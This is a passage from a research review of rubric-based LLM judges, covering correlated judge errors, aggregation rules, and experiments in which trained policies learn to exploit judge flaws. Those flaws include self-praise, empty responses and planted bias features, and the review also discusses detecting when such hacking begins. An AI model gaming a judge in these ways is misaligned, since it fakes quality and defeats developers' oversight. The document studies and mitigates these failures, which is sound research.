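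Matching the evidence to each sub-question can still be difficult. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims and had people mark the passages of news articles that bore on each one. Splitting helped when each sub-claim came with its own passages. When all the evidence was repeated after every sub-claim, splitting didn't help and often made results worse. Wrong answers on sub-claims also carried over into the final verdict, though abstaining when unsure did less damage than guessing.

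A judge with a rubric usually doesn't run a search, so it would probably lose less than the nine points the strong checker lost. Rubrics also differ from fact-checking in that they split the requirements rather than the answer.

### What a split can lose

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested this difference directly. A judge saw a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. Omissions counted against the candidate. On 400 candidates from ASQA, a set of questions with several valid answers, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 85.0 percent of the time with an undivided rubric. Splitting the candidate into claims lowered this to 77.8 percent, and splitting the reference into claims raised it to 97.5 percent.

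Splitting the candidate answer into claims can miss omissions, because every claim in an incomplete answer can be true and a list of those claims doesn't show what is missing. When GPT-4.1 split the candidate, it recognised only 16 percent of the incomplete answers. On TruthfulQA, where the bad answers are common misconceptions that contradict the reference, splitting the candidate was at least as accurate as the undivided rubric for all four judges.

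Zhang made the incomplete ASQA answers mechanically, by taking half of the reference content. On 60 candidates that Zhang labelled by hand, with more tolerance for omissions, splitting the candidate was slightly more accurate than the alternatives and splitting the reference was the least accurate. The best split therefore depends on whether completeness matters. This is fairly encouraging for decomposed verification, because a rubric resembles a split reference in listing what an answer should contain.

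Any split can easily separate a claim from the context needed to check it. "She won it in 1911" can't be checked without the sentence that named the person and the prize. Hu and colleagues found such vague references among the errors that turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and two of the 11 faults in *VetScore* were of this kind.

Splitting a judgement can also lose the relations between its parts. "The firm cut its prices, and so its sales rose" splits into a price cut and a rise in sales, and both may be true even if the cut did not cause the rise. The same problem arises with the two hands of the 4:45 clock. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* includes relationships as a type of question for this reason, but that works only if the splitting step identifies the relationship.

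Splitting a judgement also tends to give important and trivial questions similar weight. Lee and colleagues count every "yes" equally, so a spelling question weighs as much as one about the main point. Irrelevant questions can also mislead the judge. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that yes/no sub-questions made a model worse at checking numerical claims, mainly because some of them concerned side issues and the model's reasoning followed them.

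Explicit weights are a partial remedy, since experts may set them badly. Aich and colleagues asked a panel of five expert personas, all played by GPT-5.5, which criteria in expert-written rubrics were essential, and compared the answers with the rubrics' weights. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score, the criteria the panel considered less essential carried more weight. This shows that the experts disagreed with a language model, and the experts may sometimes have been right.

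### Merged and vague criteria

In the same study, Aich and colleagues took 60 rubrics written by human experts and made 720 damaged versions, each with one kind of fault. They computed 17 measures of rubric quality before and after the damage. A language model created compound criteria by merging pairs of criteria into single pass/fail statements. It created vague criteria by replacing quantities and checkable conditions with words that left the decision to the grader's taste.

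Merging criteria made the rubrics look better on one measure, the average relevance of a criterion to the task's objectives. It rose by 1.5 standard deviations, and rose further as more criteria were merged, because a merged criterion covers more of the task. Rewarding a rubric-writing model for average relevance during training would therefore push it towards compound criteria.

Vague criteria also had a measurable effect, although a classifier using the 17 measures often confused them with criteria that lack the information needed to check a fact. Overall, the classifier identified the type of damage in 75.0 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to name the fault by reading the rubrics and was correct in 56.7 percent of cases. It recognised only 18 percent of the undamaged rubrics as sound, so a developer can't simply ask a strong model whether a list of criteria is good.

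These measures describe the text of a rubric. No judge graded answers with the damaged versions, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a judge loses when the criteria are merged or made vague.

### Ordinary answers and answers selected to score well

Nearly all of these comparisons use answers that nobody had optimised against the judge. The JudgeBench pairs are ordinary GPT-4o answers, the dialogue responses come from an older benchmark, and Zhang made the incomplete answers from reference texts. Lee and colleagues say that using checklists in training is outside their scope.

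The JudgeBench pairs would rarely expose a loophole like the stock phrase that sounds like careful reasoning, but best-of-N sampling could find it even without training. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the judge say "Yes" to every question. The phrase would appear about 0.7 times on average in the 700 answers of the JudgeBench pairs. In best-of-N sampling, the chance that at least one answer contains it is 63 percent with 1,000 answers and over 99.9 percent with 8,192. An answer with the phrase gets full marks, so the system returns it unless an honest answer also gets full marks.

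Zhang tested a small disturbance by adding a fixed sentence of filler to the candidate. On 50 ASQA examples, this changed one to three verdicts when the judge split the candidate and two to five when it used the undivided rubric. These counts are too small to tell the methods apart, and a fixed sentence is a weak substitute for a policy that keeps trying new ones.

Shen and colleagues went furthest by training two models against their refined rubrics, since they call training the "natural stress test" for judges. The reward of Qwen3-4B rose by up to 160 percent, compared with 10 to 20 percent under earlier rubric methods. These percentages are weak evidence of quality, because each method computes its reward from its own rubrics. The trained models also improved on two outside benchmarks, and Qwen3-4B's accuracy on hard medical conversations rose 5.5 points. That is better evidence, but both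 benchmarks also use rubrics, so the models could have improved by learning a habit that rubric judges generally score highly.

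## Does fooling one question fool the others?

The independence premise fails if a recurring pattern in the policy's outputs raises the judge's scores on every criterion at once, and splitting the judgement then gives less protection.

Take bad outputs that fail all three criteria on a list, and suppose each question wrongly passes 10 percent of them. If the errors are independent, all three questions together pass 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent. Now suppose instead that 5 percent of the bad outputs have some feature that makes the judge answer "Yes" to everything, while errors on the other 95 percent stay independent. With m questions, the share of bad outputs that passes all of them is

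0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1^m.

| Questions | Pass all, independent errors | Pass all, if 5 percent fool every question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

Adding questions beyond the third hardly helps. Asking several questions filters out errors specific to one of them, but with three questions, 98 percent of what still gets through would fool the judge on any question.

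Searching over many outputs widens the difference. Among 60 bad outputs, the chance that at least one passes all three questions is 6 percent with independent errors and 96 percent with the shared feature.

### One judge, one output, the same biases

One model usually answers every question about the same output, so there is good reason to expect shared errors. If a judge favours answers that are long, warm in tone or full of confident claims, it can score them too generously on every criterion. In one-call grading, where the judge returns verdicts on all the criteria together, one verdict may also influence the next. Separate-call grading, with one call per criterion, removes that influence, but the same model still reads the same text.

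The nearest measurement comes from essay marking, where a rater's overall impression often makes their scores on separate traits move together, an effect known as halo. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) looked for halo in 12 language-model judges. After allowing for real differences between essays, the scores on separate traits still correlated at 0.26 on average, and at 0.15 to 0.49 for individual judges. This was clearly more than in one group of human raters and about the same as in another, but the paper warns against comparing such values across different marking schemes, including in its own comparison. So a judge's scores on separate traits share something besides the quality of the essay, but it is unclear whether they share more than a human rater's scores do.

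A precise rubric can remove some of the shared biases. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small judges marked exam answers with a rubric that contained the official answer. They favoured neither longer answers nor answers from their own model family, both well-known biases in judges that compare pairs of answers. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less with each other. Most of the benefit came from the official answer, which essays and medical advice usually lack.

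Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that many judges, including leading commercial models of the time, sometimes accepted responses with no content, even when given the correct answer. This happened on both mathematics and general questions, and larger judges were often more vulnerable. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a majority vote over several verdicts reliably helped. These judges gave one verdict per response rather than grading a list of criteria. But an empty response fails every criterion that asks for content, and a judge that accepts it is evidently not responding to anything a criterion describes, so rewording the question seems unlikely to help much.

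*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that score images. With one of two underlying models, text laid over an image shifted the scores of a single-question judge more than those of the decomposed judges, but optimised changes raised the scores of both kinds.

### Planting a bias in the judge

A real judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of the outputs, so it is difficult to tell which bias a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting the bias themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second judge looks only for a planted feature. The policy's reward is

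reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus,

where the bonus is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 otherwise. Because the two parts are recorded separately, it is possible to watch the reward and the rubric score come apart.

They planted four biases, one at a time. These favoured particular words, phrases of blessing and reassurance, a fixed format, and self-praise, such as a closing remark that the answer meets every requirement. They trained Qwen3-4B as the policy, using GRPO on either instruction following or health questions. Both judges were copies of Qwen3.5-27B.

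The bonus is added to the total rather than to any criterion, so it models the case where the independence premise fails completely. Doubling the number of criteria would leave the bonus unchanged. CHERRL shows what a policy does when a judge has such a bias, but not how common these biases are in real judges.

The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight combinations, where the reward kept rising while the rubric score fell or levelled off. The exceptions were the tone bias in instruction following and the format bias in health questions, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those features on those tasks. Wang and colleagues defined the start of hacking as the step at which the planted feature had become common among high-scoring answers and the gap between reward and rubric score had passed a threshold.

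| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (training step) | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
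| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

Before training, the policy scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on the health benchmark. All three biases left it below its starting score in instruction following, but only self-praise did so on health questions.

The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking, divides the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. A ratio of 1 means the feature has no connection with success, and 0.53 means the odds are about half as high among the successful answers. On both tasks, the lower the ratio, the later the onset. A likely reason is that training on good answers reinforces whatever usually comes with them, so a feature that accompanies success spreads before the bonus has had much effect. A feature that tends to accompany failure must first overcome the pressure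 against it. The order was the same for bonuses from 0.3 to 1.

How fast hacking grew after onset depended instead on how easily the policy could produce the feature. When simply asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the words every time, the tone in 99 percent of attempts and self-praise in 95 percent, but the format in only 66 percent. In five of the six hacked runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40 percent within 100 steps of onset. The exception was the format bias, where use of the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent of answers, regardless of the size of the bonus.

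These results come from a handful of runs with one small policy, but the late onsets suggest that short tests can miss reward hacking. A developer who stopped either self-praise run at step 400 would have seen nothing wrong, yet self-praise later did the most damage on both tasks.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in the training log, using the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the split between rubric score and bonus. The better version of the agent placed the onset within 16 steps of the reference in five of the six runs, and was 82 steps late in the format run. This is consistent with the result of Moya and colleagues that prompts, answers and rewards alone cannot separate a clean run from a hacked one, because the agent also applies its own standard of a good answer, which comes from outside the record. The features it had to find were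 also conspicuous.

### Predicting which loophole training will find

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied flaws that judges already have, rather than planted biases. Before training, they recorded their predictions of which flaw a policy would exploit first. The judges compared each answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer and gave a single verdict.

Their prediction uses a quantity they call exposure:

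exposure = responses per training step × share that show the pattern × judge's false-positive rate on it.

A pattern's exposure is the number of times per step that the policy can expect a reward for it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4 percent of responses and fools the judge 60 percent of the time has an exposure of 6.1. A pattern that fools the judge 90 percent of the time but appears in only 0.3 percent of responses has an exposure of 0.7.

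The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced any of the 14 patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses. So Lyu and colleagues mixed the patterns into its fine-tuning data at different rates and then trained it against seven judges. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, each time starting with the one with the highest exposure. The judge's false-positive rate alone predicted that pattern in 6 runs, and how often the policy already produced each pattern predicted it in 2. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 increased sharply in these runs.

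Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the judges accepted about a fifth of responses early in training. An accepted exploit was therefore often the only success in its GRPO group, and it got about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy problems. Decomposed verification with a strict list of criteria could create the same conditions, because it also makes acceptance rare.

Lyu and colleagues didn't test rubrics, but we can use their exposure measure to estimate what splitting could achieve. If an output must pass every question, the false-positive rate that matters is the rate at which a pattern fools the judge on all of them. Suppose the pattern with an exposure of 6.1 has an independent 60 percent chance of fooling the judge on each question. Three questions would then reduce its exposure to 2.2, and five would reduce it to 0.8, which is lower than the exposure of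 any pattern that took off in the main runs. If the pattern instead fools the judge on every question together, its exposure stays at 6.1. By this estimate, splitting works against loopholes that are specific to a question but leaves general ones for training to find.

The study's main weakness is its dependence on fine-tuning. In the main runs, the seeded strings replaced about a quarter of the examples, and in three control runs without them, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps. Six further runs with only two patterns, at 3 to 3.8 percent of the data, again confirmed the predictions. But a larger policy may produce patterns that are not among the 14.

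### Programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run in parallel, and the majority output is used. Advocates of the method assumed that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

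Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 percent of cases. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently.

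The faults came from ordinary misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not at the limited precision of the task. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle between them can be 0 degrees but forgot 180. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing catches the unusual faults and leaves the common ones.

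Proponents of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Later, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can simply assume independent failure, and that experiments can't establish it at the very high reliability life-critical systems need.

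If 27 people working separately make the same mistakes, there is much less reason to expect independent errors from one model answering three questions about one picture. Still, no more than 8 of the 27 programs in the experiment failed on the same case, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right on all one million test cases. As Knight and Leveson note, correlated errors made redundancy less effective than the theory predicted, but still useful.

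The radar cases were random, though, whereas training a policy is roughly a search for outputs that fool most of the judge's sub-questions.

### Getting a second opinion from another model

The arithmetic at the start also shows that adding a check with independent errors helps much more than asking the same judge another question. If 5 percent of bad outputs fool the judge on every question, a fourth question to that judge lowers the share of bad outputs that pass from 5.10 to 5.01 percent. A fourth check that also has a 10 percent error rate, but errs independently of the judge, lowers it to 0.51 percent.

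An obvious candidate is a different model. How much it adds depends on the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors. A standard formula turns n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

However large n is, the result cannot exceed 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers, most of them now outdated. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas the expected number would be less than one if their errors were independent. The 5 percent that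 fools everything is therefore plausible, although reasonable people may disagree on some of those 51 items.

Newer models are no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Frontier judges from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did with each other. This resembles one of Knight and Leveson's explanations, that the easy, individual mistakes disappear first and the common ones remain.

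The errors of frontier models and small open-weight models, by contrast, had a correlation of only 0.07. If a frontier judge is wrong on 8 percent of pairs, it and a second frontier judge are both wrong on about 5 percent. With a small judge that is wrong on 34 percent, both are wrong on about 3.6 percent, so the much weaker model is the better safeguard. But the small judge also contradicts the frontier judge on about 30 percent of the pairs where the frontier judge is right. As a veto it would reject many good answers, and in a plain vote it helps little. A majority vote of eleven judges of both kinds reached 91.5 percent accuracy, compared with 93.3 percent for the three frontier judges alone.

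On one dataset, one model's errors under two prompt styles were slightly less correlated than the errors of different models, and on another they were clearly more correlated. So some shared errors must come from the answers, or from what all these models learned in training, rather than from using the same model.

Those studies looked at whole verdicts, while *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judges criterion by criterion. It compared Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek that reason before they answer. On the 84 graded criteria where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96 percent of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer. Based on their usual error rates for the same criterion and human score, about 50 percent would have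 been expected. The result was nearly the same whether the criteria were graded in one call or in separate calls, so asking about each criterion separately did not make the judges' errors less alike. A second classifier had 86.5 percent of its confident errors repeated, compared with an expected 48 percent.

These figures probably overstate the danger for training. Where several people had rated the answer, they disagreed among themselves on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so many of these errors are debatable. Jev and the language models also tended to score lower than people did on six of the seven datasets with graded criteria. A policy can exploit leniency that judges share, but not strictness. None of the three studies measured shared leniency on outputs that a policy had optimised against one of the judges.

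A different model is thus worth having, but calling three frontier models on each criterion buys much less than three opinions.

### Retraining the judge, and checking with code

Developers can also repair the judge by retraining it. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of responses that open well but have no content after that, all labelled as wrong, to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judges almost never accepted the empty test responses, even though none of those responses had been in the training data, and they agreed with human verdicts as well as before. Retraining removes a known kind of shared error for every question at once, which rewording the questions does not do, but someone has to discover the weakness first.

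Code is the most independent check available, because a program does not respond to tone, length or self-praise. A short program can test all four criteria in the JSON rubric of Aich and colleagues, for instance. For the 4:45 clock, text-recognition software could look for digits on the face, but it could not check the hands.

The program's effect depends on what it tests for. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one pattern outright. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had been exploiting a different pattern and exploited it again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and exploitation began 10 and 20 steps later with another pattern. Banning a known trick leaves the others available. Developers can test that the output is valid JSON with the two required fields without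 knowing any tricks, but only some requirements can be tested this way, and developers seldom need a judge for those.

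## How the answers are combined into one reward

The aggregation premise requires the total reward to be high only if nearly all the criteria pass. The most common formula, a weighted average, doesn't ensure this, and the stricter alternatives have their own drawbacks.

### Six rules and two clocks

Suppose an image generator draws two clocks for the 4:45 prompt, and the judge answers the questions about the hour, second and minute hands. The first, a false clock, has the hour and second hands right but the minute hand wrong, so the judge's probabilities of "Yes" are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10. The second, a mediocre clock, is roughly right everywhere and gets 0.70 on each question. In the table, sᵢ is the score on criterion i and wᵢ is its weight. All weights are equal here, and the veto covers the minute hand.

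| Rule | Formula | False clock | Mediocre clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Product | s₁ × s₂ × … × sₘ | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Minimum | min(s₁, …, sₘ) | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 if every sᵢ ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass threshold | 1 if the weighted average ≥ 0.6, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average with a veto | 0 if a veto criterion scores below 0.5, otherwise the weighted average | 0 | 0.70 |

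When the scores are averaged, a gain on one criterion offsets an equal loss on another. If the generator raises the false clock's two good scores from 0.95 to 1.00 without correcting the minute hand, the clock's average rises to 0.70, the same as the mediocre clock's. The same change raises the product only from 0.09 to 0.10 and leaves the minimum at 0.10.

The pass threshold has the same weakness. In the clock example, a threshold of 0.68 would exclude the false clock, but only until its two easy scores rose to 0.97. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a pass threshold to grade AI agents. Several judges vote on each criterion, the weights of the passed criteria add up to a score out of 100, and the task passes if the score reaches a set level.

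A veto prevents this for the criteria it covers. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a reward for reasoning about images, a confirmed violation of a "pitfall" criterion cancels the credit for the answer and for all the positive criteria. A technical failure, such as a reply from the judge that the software can't parse, doesn't trigger the veto. But the developer has to know in advance which failures are unacceptable. For example, if the veto covered only the second hand, the false clock would still score 0.67.

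Subtracting a penalty is milder than a veto, because a policy can offset the penalty if the reward has other positive terms. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) reward correct answers to medical multiple-choice questions and deduct points for two known tricks: giving the answer without reasoning, and writing outside the required format.

The rules also push a gradient-guided search in different directions. Sabour and colleagues added up sigmoid scores, and the slope of such a score with respect to the judge's logit gap is s(1 − s). For the false clock, that is 0.09 for the minute hand and about 0.05 for each of the others. If the minute hand's score drops to 0.01, its slope is also about 0.01, and the same small change in the logit gap then raises the sum about five times as much on a hand that is already right. So the sum gives the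 search very little gradient on a criterion that the picture fails badly.

Adding the logarithms of the scores corrects this. The slope becomes 1 − s, which is 0.90 for the minute hand and 0.05 for each of the others. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so this rule ranks pictures in the same order as the product does. The false clock gets −2.41 and the mediocre one gets −1.07.

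### Log-sigmoid rewards as a logical AND

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) introduced the method of adding log-sigmoid rewards in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They wanted a policy whose answers are both helpful and harmless, and had a separate reward model for each property.

Their derivation starts from a standard form of reinforcement learning, which maximises the expected utility u of an answer minus γ times the KL divergence from the original policy π₀. The best policy under this objective gives an answer y the probability

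π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(u(y)/γ).

Take γ = 1 and let u be the logarithm of the probability that y is good. Then exp(u) is that probability, and the trained policy writes what the original policy writes when its answers are good. To require several properties at once, u has to be the logarithm of the probability that all of them hold. If the judgements on the different properties are independent for any given answer, this is a sum:

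u(y) = Σ log σ(rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(ref)).

Here σ is the sigmoid, rᵢ(y) is the reward model's score for property i, and rᵢ(ref) is the score of a reference answer that counts as good enough. When they combined the two properties, they based these reference scores on the scores of the original model's answers, for example by using the median. A yes/no judge needs no reference, since the sigmoid of its logit gap is already a probability.

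Wang and colleagues compare an answer that has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two properties with one that has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw scores add up to the same total for both answers, but the log-sigmoid sum favours the balanced one by a factor of 1.8. Adding raw scores works even less well for the clocks, where the three logit gaps total 3.69 for the false clock and 2.54 for the mediocre one. A search that maximised this total would choose the false clock, which has the wrong minute hand.

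The logarithm also limits how much a policy can gain by raising a score that is already high. Raising an answer's chance of being good from 0.99 to 0.999 makes it ten times as likely under the trained policy with raw scores, but only 1.01 times as likely with log-sigmoid rewards. This matters for reward hacking because a reward model probably can't tell such answers apart reliably.

In the experiments, an answer won if it beat the original model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by a larger reward model outside the training loop. The log-sigmoid sum produced winning answers more often than the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores, both under best-of-N with up to 191 samples and under reinforcement learning. It was already ahead at low optimisation pressure, where there was little hacking to prevent, so Wang and colleagues attribute that part of the gain to combining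 the scores as a logical AND. At high pressure, the weighted sum's results got worse and the gap widened. The policy trained on the log-sigmoid sum also relied less on the shortcuts of formatting everything as a list and telling users to consult a professional.

The models were small and are now old, and they were tested on only two properties. The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the others, so it may have shared some of their errors. The independence assumption is also a restriction. Wang and colleagues call the general problem impossible, because separate scores don't show how the properties interact. A picture that fools the judge on all three clock questions, scoring 0.95 on each, still gets a product of 0.86, well above that of the genuine but mediocre clock.

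### Same criteria, different rule

Experiments that keep the criteria fixed and change the rule for combining the verdicts can test whether policies use easy passes to make up for failures. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports such an experiment on medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using a weighted sum of rubric verdicts as the reward. Coverage, the score on criteria of the kind used in training, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, the score on physician-written criteria never used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

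The incentive to name items without analysing them was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore drop its key recommendation, name one more relevant item, and gain about six points.

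They then sorted the same criteria, word for word, into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if every criterion in it was met. In another version, called ProRubric, a language model rewrote each group as one description and added a failure clause, which is a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids credit for the whole group.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
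| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while new weights and shorter answers recovered almost nothing. Partial credit for each group did as well as all-or-nothing credit, so strictness does not explain the gain. Letting the judge weigh the whole list itself did about as well, at 36.7.

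This is good evidence that scoring every criterion alone and adding up the results encourages reward hacking. It is weaker evidence for the product or the all-or-nothing formula, because the judge read each group of criteria as one text and returned one verdict, so there were no separate verdicts within a group for a formula to combine. In effect, the researchers turned narrow criteria back into compound ones, which partly undoes the split.

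Every version trained with a rubric reward also stayed far below the untrained model on appropriateness. The group scores are still summed, so a policy can offset a failed group with points from another. ProRubric's answers also grew from 3,000 characters before training to 9,800 after it. The effect also depends on the subject. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, and in writing, appropriateness rose by 16 points under the plain weighted sum.

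### What strict rules cost

Under an all-or-nothing rule, an answer that meets two of three conditions gets the same reward as one that meets none. This is a particular problem for GRPO, which relies only on differences in reward within a group of answers. If an untrained policy meets each of three conditions 20 percent of the time, independently, an answer meets all three 0.8 percent of the time, and 94 percent of groups of eight contain no success. Every reward in such a group is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the group provides no training signal. If the reward is instead the average of the three verdicts, all eight rewards are equal in only about 0.5 percent of groups.

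For this reason, *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) requires a GRPO reward to differ whenever answers differ in quality, and to keep partial credit. In the single-group version of ProRubric, every answer received the same reward in about two thirds of the groups. This version still matched the others on appropriateness and lost only 1.5 points of coverage, so training can tolerate many groups that provide no training signal.

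A product of probabilities avoids exact ties. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so products of 0.001 and 0.002 end up as far apart as products of 0.4 and 0.8. The policy can then learn even when every response in the group is poor, but differences that small may be noise in the judge.

Strict rules also make false negatives more damaging. Suppose the judge misreads the minute hand of a perfect clock and gives the picture 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10. The perfect clock then gets the same rewards as the false clock: 0.09 under the product and 0 under the all-or-nothing rule, compared with 0.67 under the average. No formula can separate the two pictures, because their scores are the same. A strict rule is better if low scores usually come from flaws in the policy's output, and a forgiving rule is better if they usually come from the judge's errors.

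Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, looked for something in between for criteria that depend on others, such as the colour of a bicycle. A strict gate, like the rule of Ban and colleagues, gives the colour no credit if the bicycle is missing. The soft gate of Lv and colleagues only reduces the credit:

adjusted score = s × [q + (1 − q)λ],

where s is the score for the colour, q is the probability that the bicycle is there, and λ is the share of credit that survives if it isn't. With s = 0.9, q = 0.4 and λ = 0.2, the colour earns 0.47. A strict gate with a cut-off of 0.5 would give it 0, and a plain sum would count the full 0.9.

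They trained two policies under each rule, with the same criteria, judge and data. The table shows average scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Policy | Weighted sum | Strict gate | Soft gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The strict gate was worse than no gate. When human annotators confirmed that the prerequisite held, the strict gate preserved only 23 percent of the dependent credit, compared with 65 percent for the soft gate. The benchmarks use rubrics, but in blind comparisons people also preferred the soft gate to the weighted sum 73 percent of the time, excluding ties.

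Lv and colleagues got more than half of the soft gate's gain without a new formula, by writing the prerequisites into the dependent criteria and keeping the weighted sum. This raised the average over both policies from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for the soft gate. They also tried four ways of combining several prerequisites of one criterion within the soft gate. With Qwen2.5-7B, the product, which is the strictest of the four, scored highest at 72.6, followed by the geometric mean at 70.5, the arithmetic mean at 69.4 and the maximum at 68.8.

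These results seem to conflict with the medical experiment, where all-or-nothing groups beat the weighted sum. A likely reason is that under the strict gate, one wrong verdict on a prerequisite removes the credit for everything that depends on it, whereas a judge that reads a whole group at once makes only one decision.

Some evidence favours giving each criterion separate credit, even where a program can check most of them. *Rubric as Reward*, a 2026 study of logical reasoning, used five criteria. A program checked whether the answer was correct, whether each step was logically valid and whether the format was right. The other two, use of the premises and completeness of the reasoning, required judgement. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model under five reward conditions. Accuracy was highest, at 51.8 percent, when the machine-checked criteria were weighted separately.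 This was 6.6 points above the baseline and also higher than when the same checks were combined into one reward.

The test had only 166 problems, so 6.6 points amount to 11 more correct answers, and the ranking of the conditions could easily change in a larger test. The study also found an "optimization tax", in which training improved performance on the criteria that a program could check but worsened it on the softer ones. Policies with nearly the same accuracy differed substantially in the quality of their reasoning.

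### Equal weights, unequal influence

Developers who keep the average usually try to improve it with better weights, but this seems to make little difference. The reweighted medical rubric did no better than the original. *RUBAS* (2026) trained agents to behave safely, and compared fixed weights with weights that the judge chose for each task. Safety scores differed by 0.1 to 3.0 points across three models, and were mostly higher with the fixed weights.

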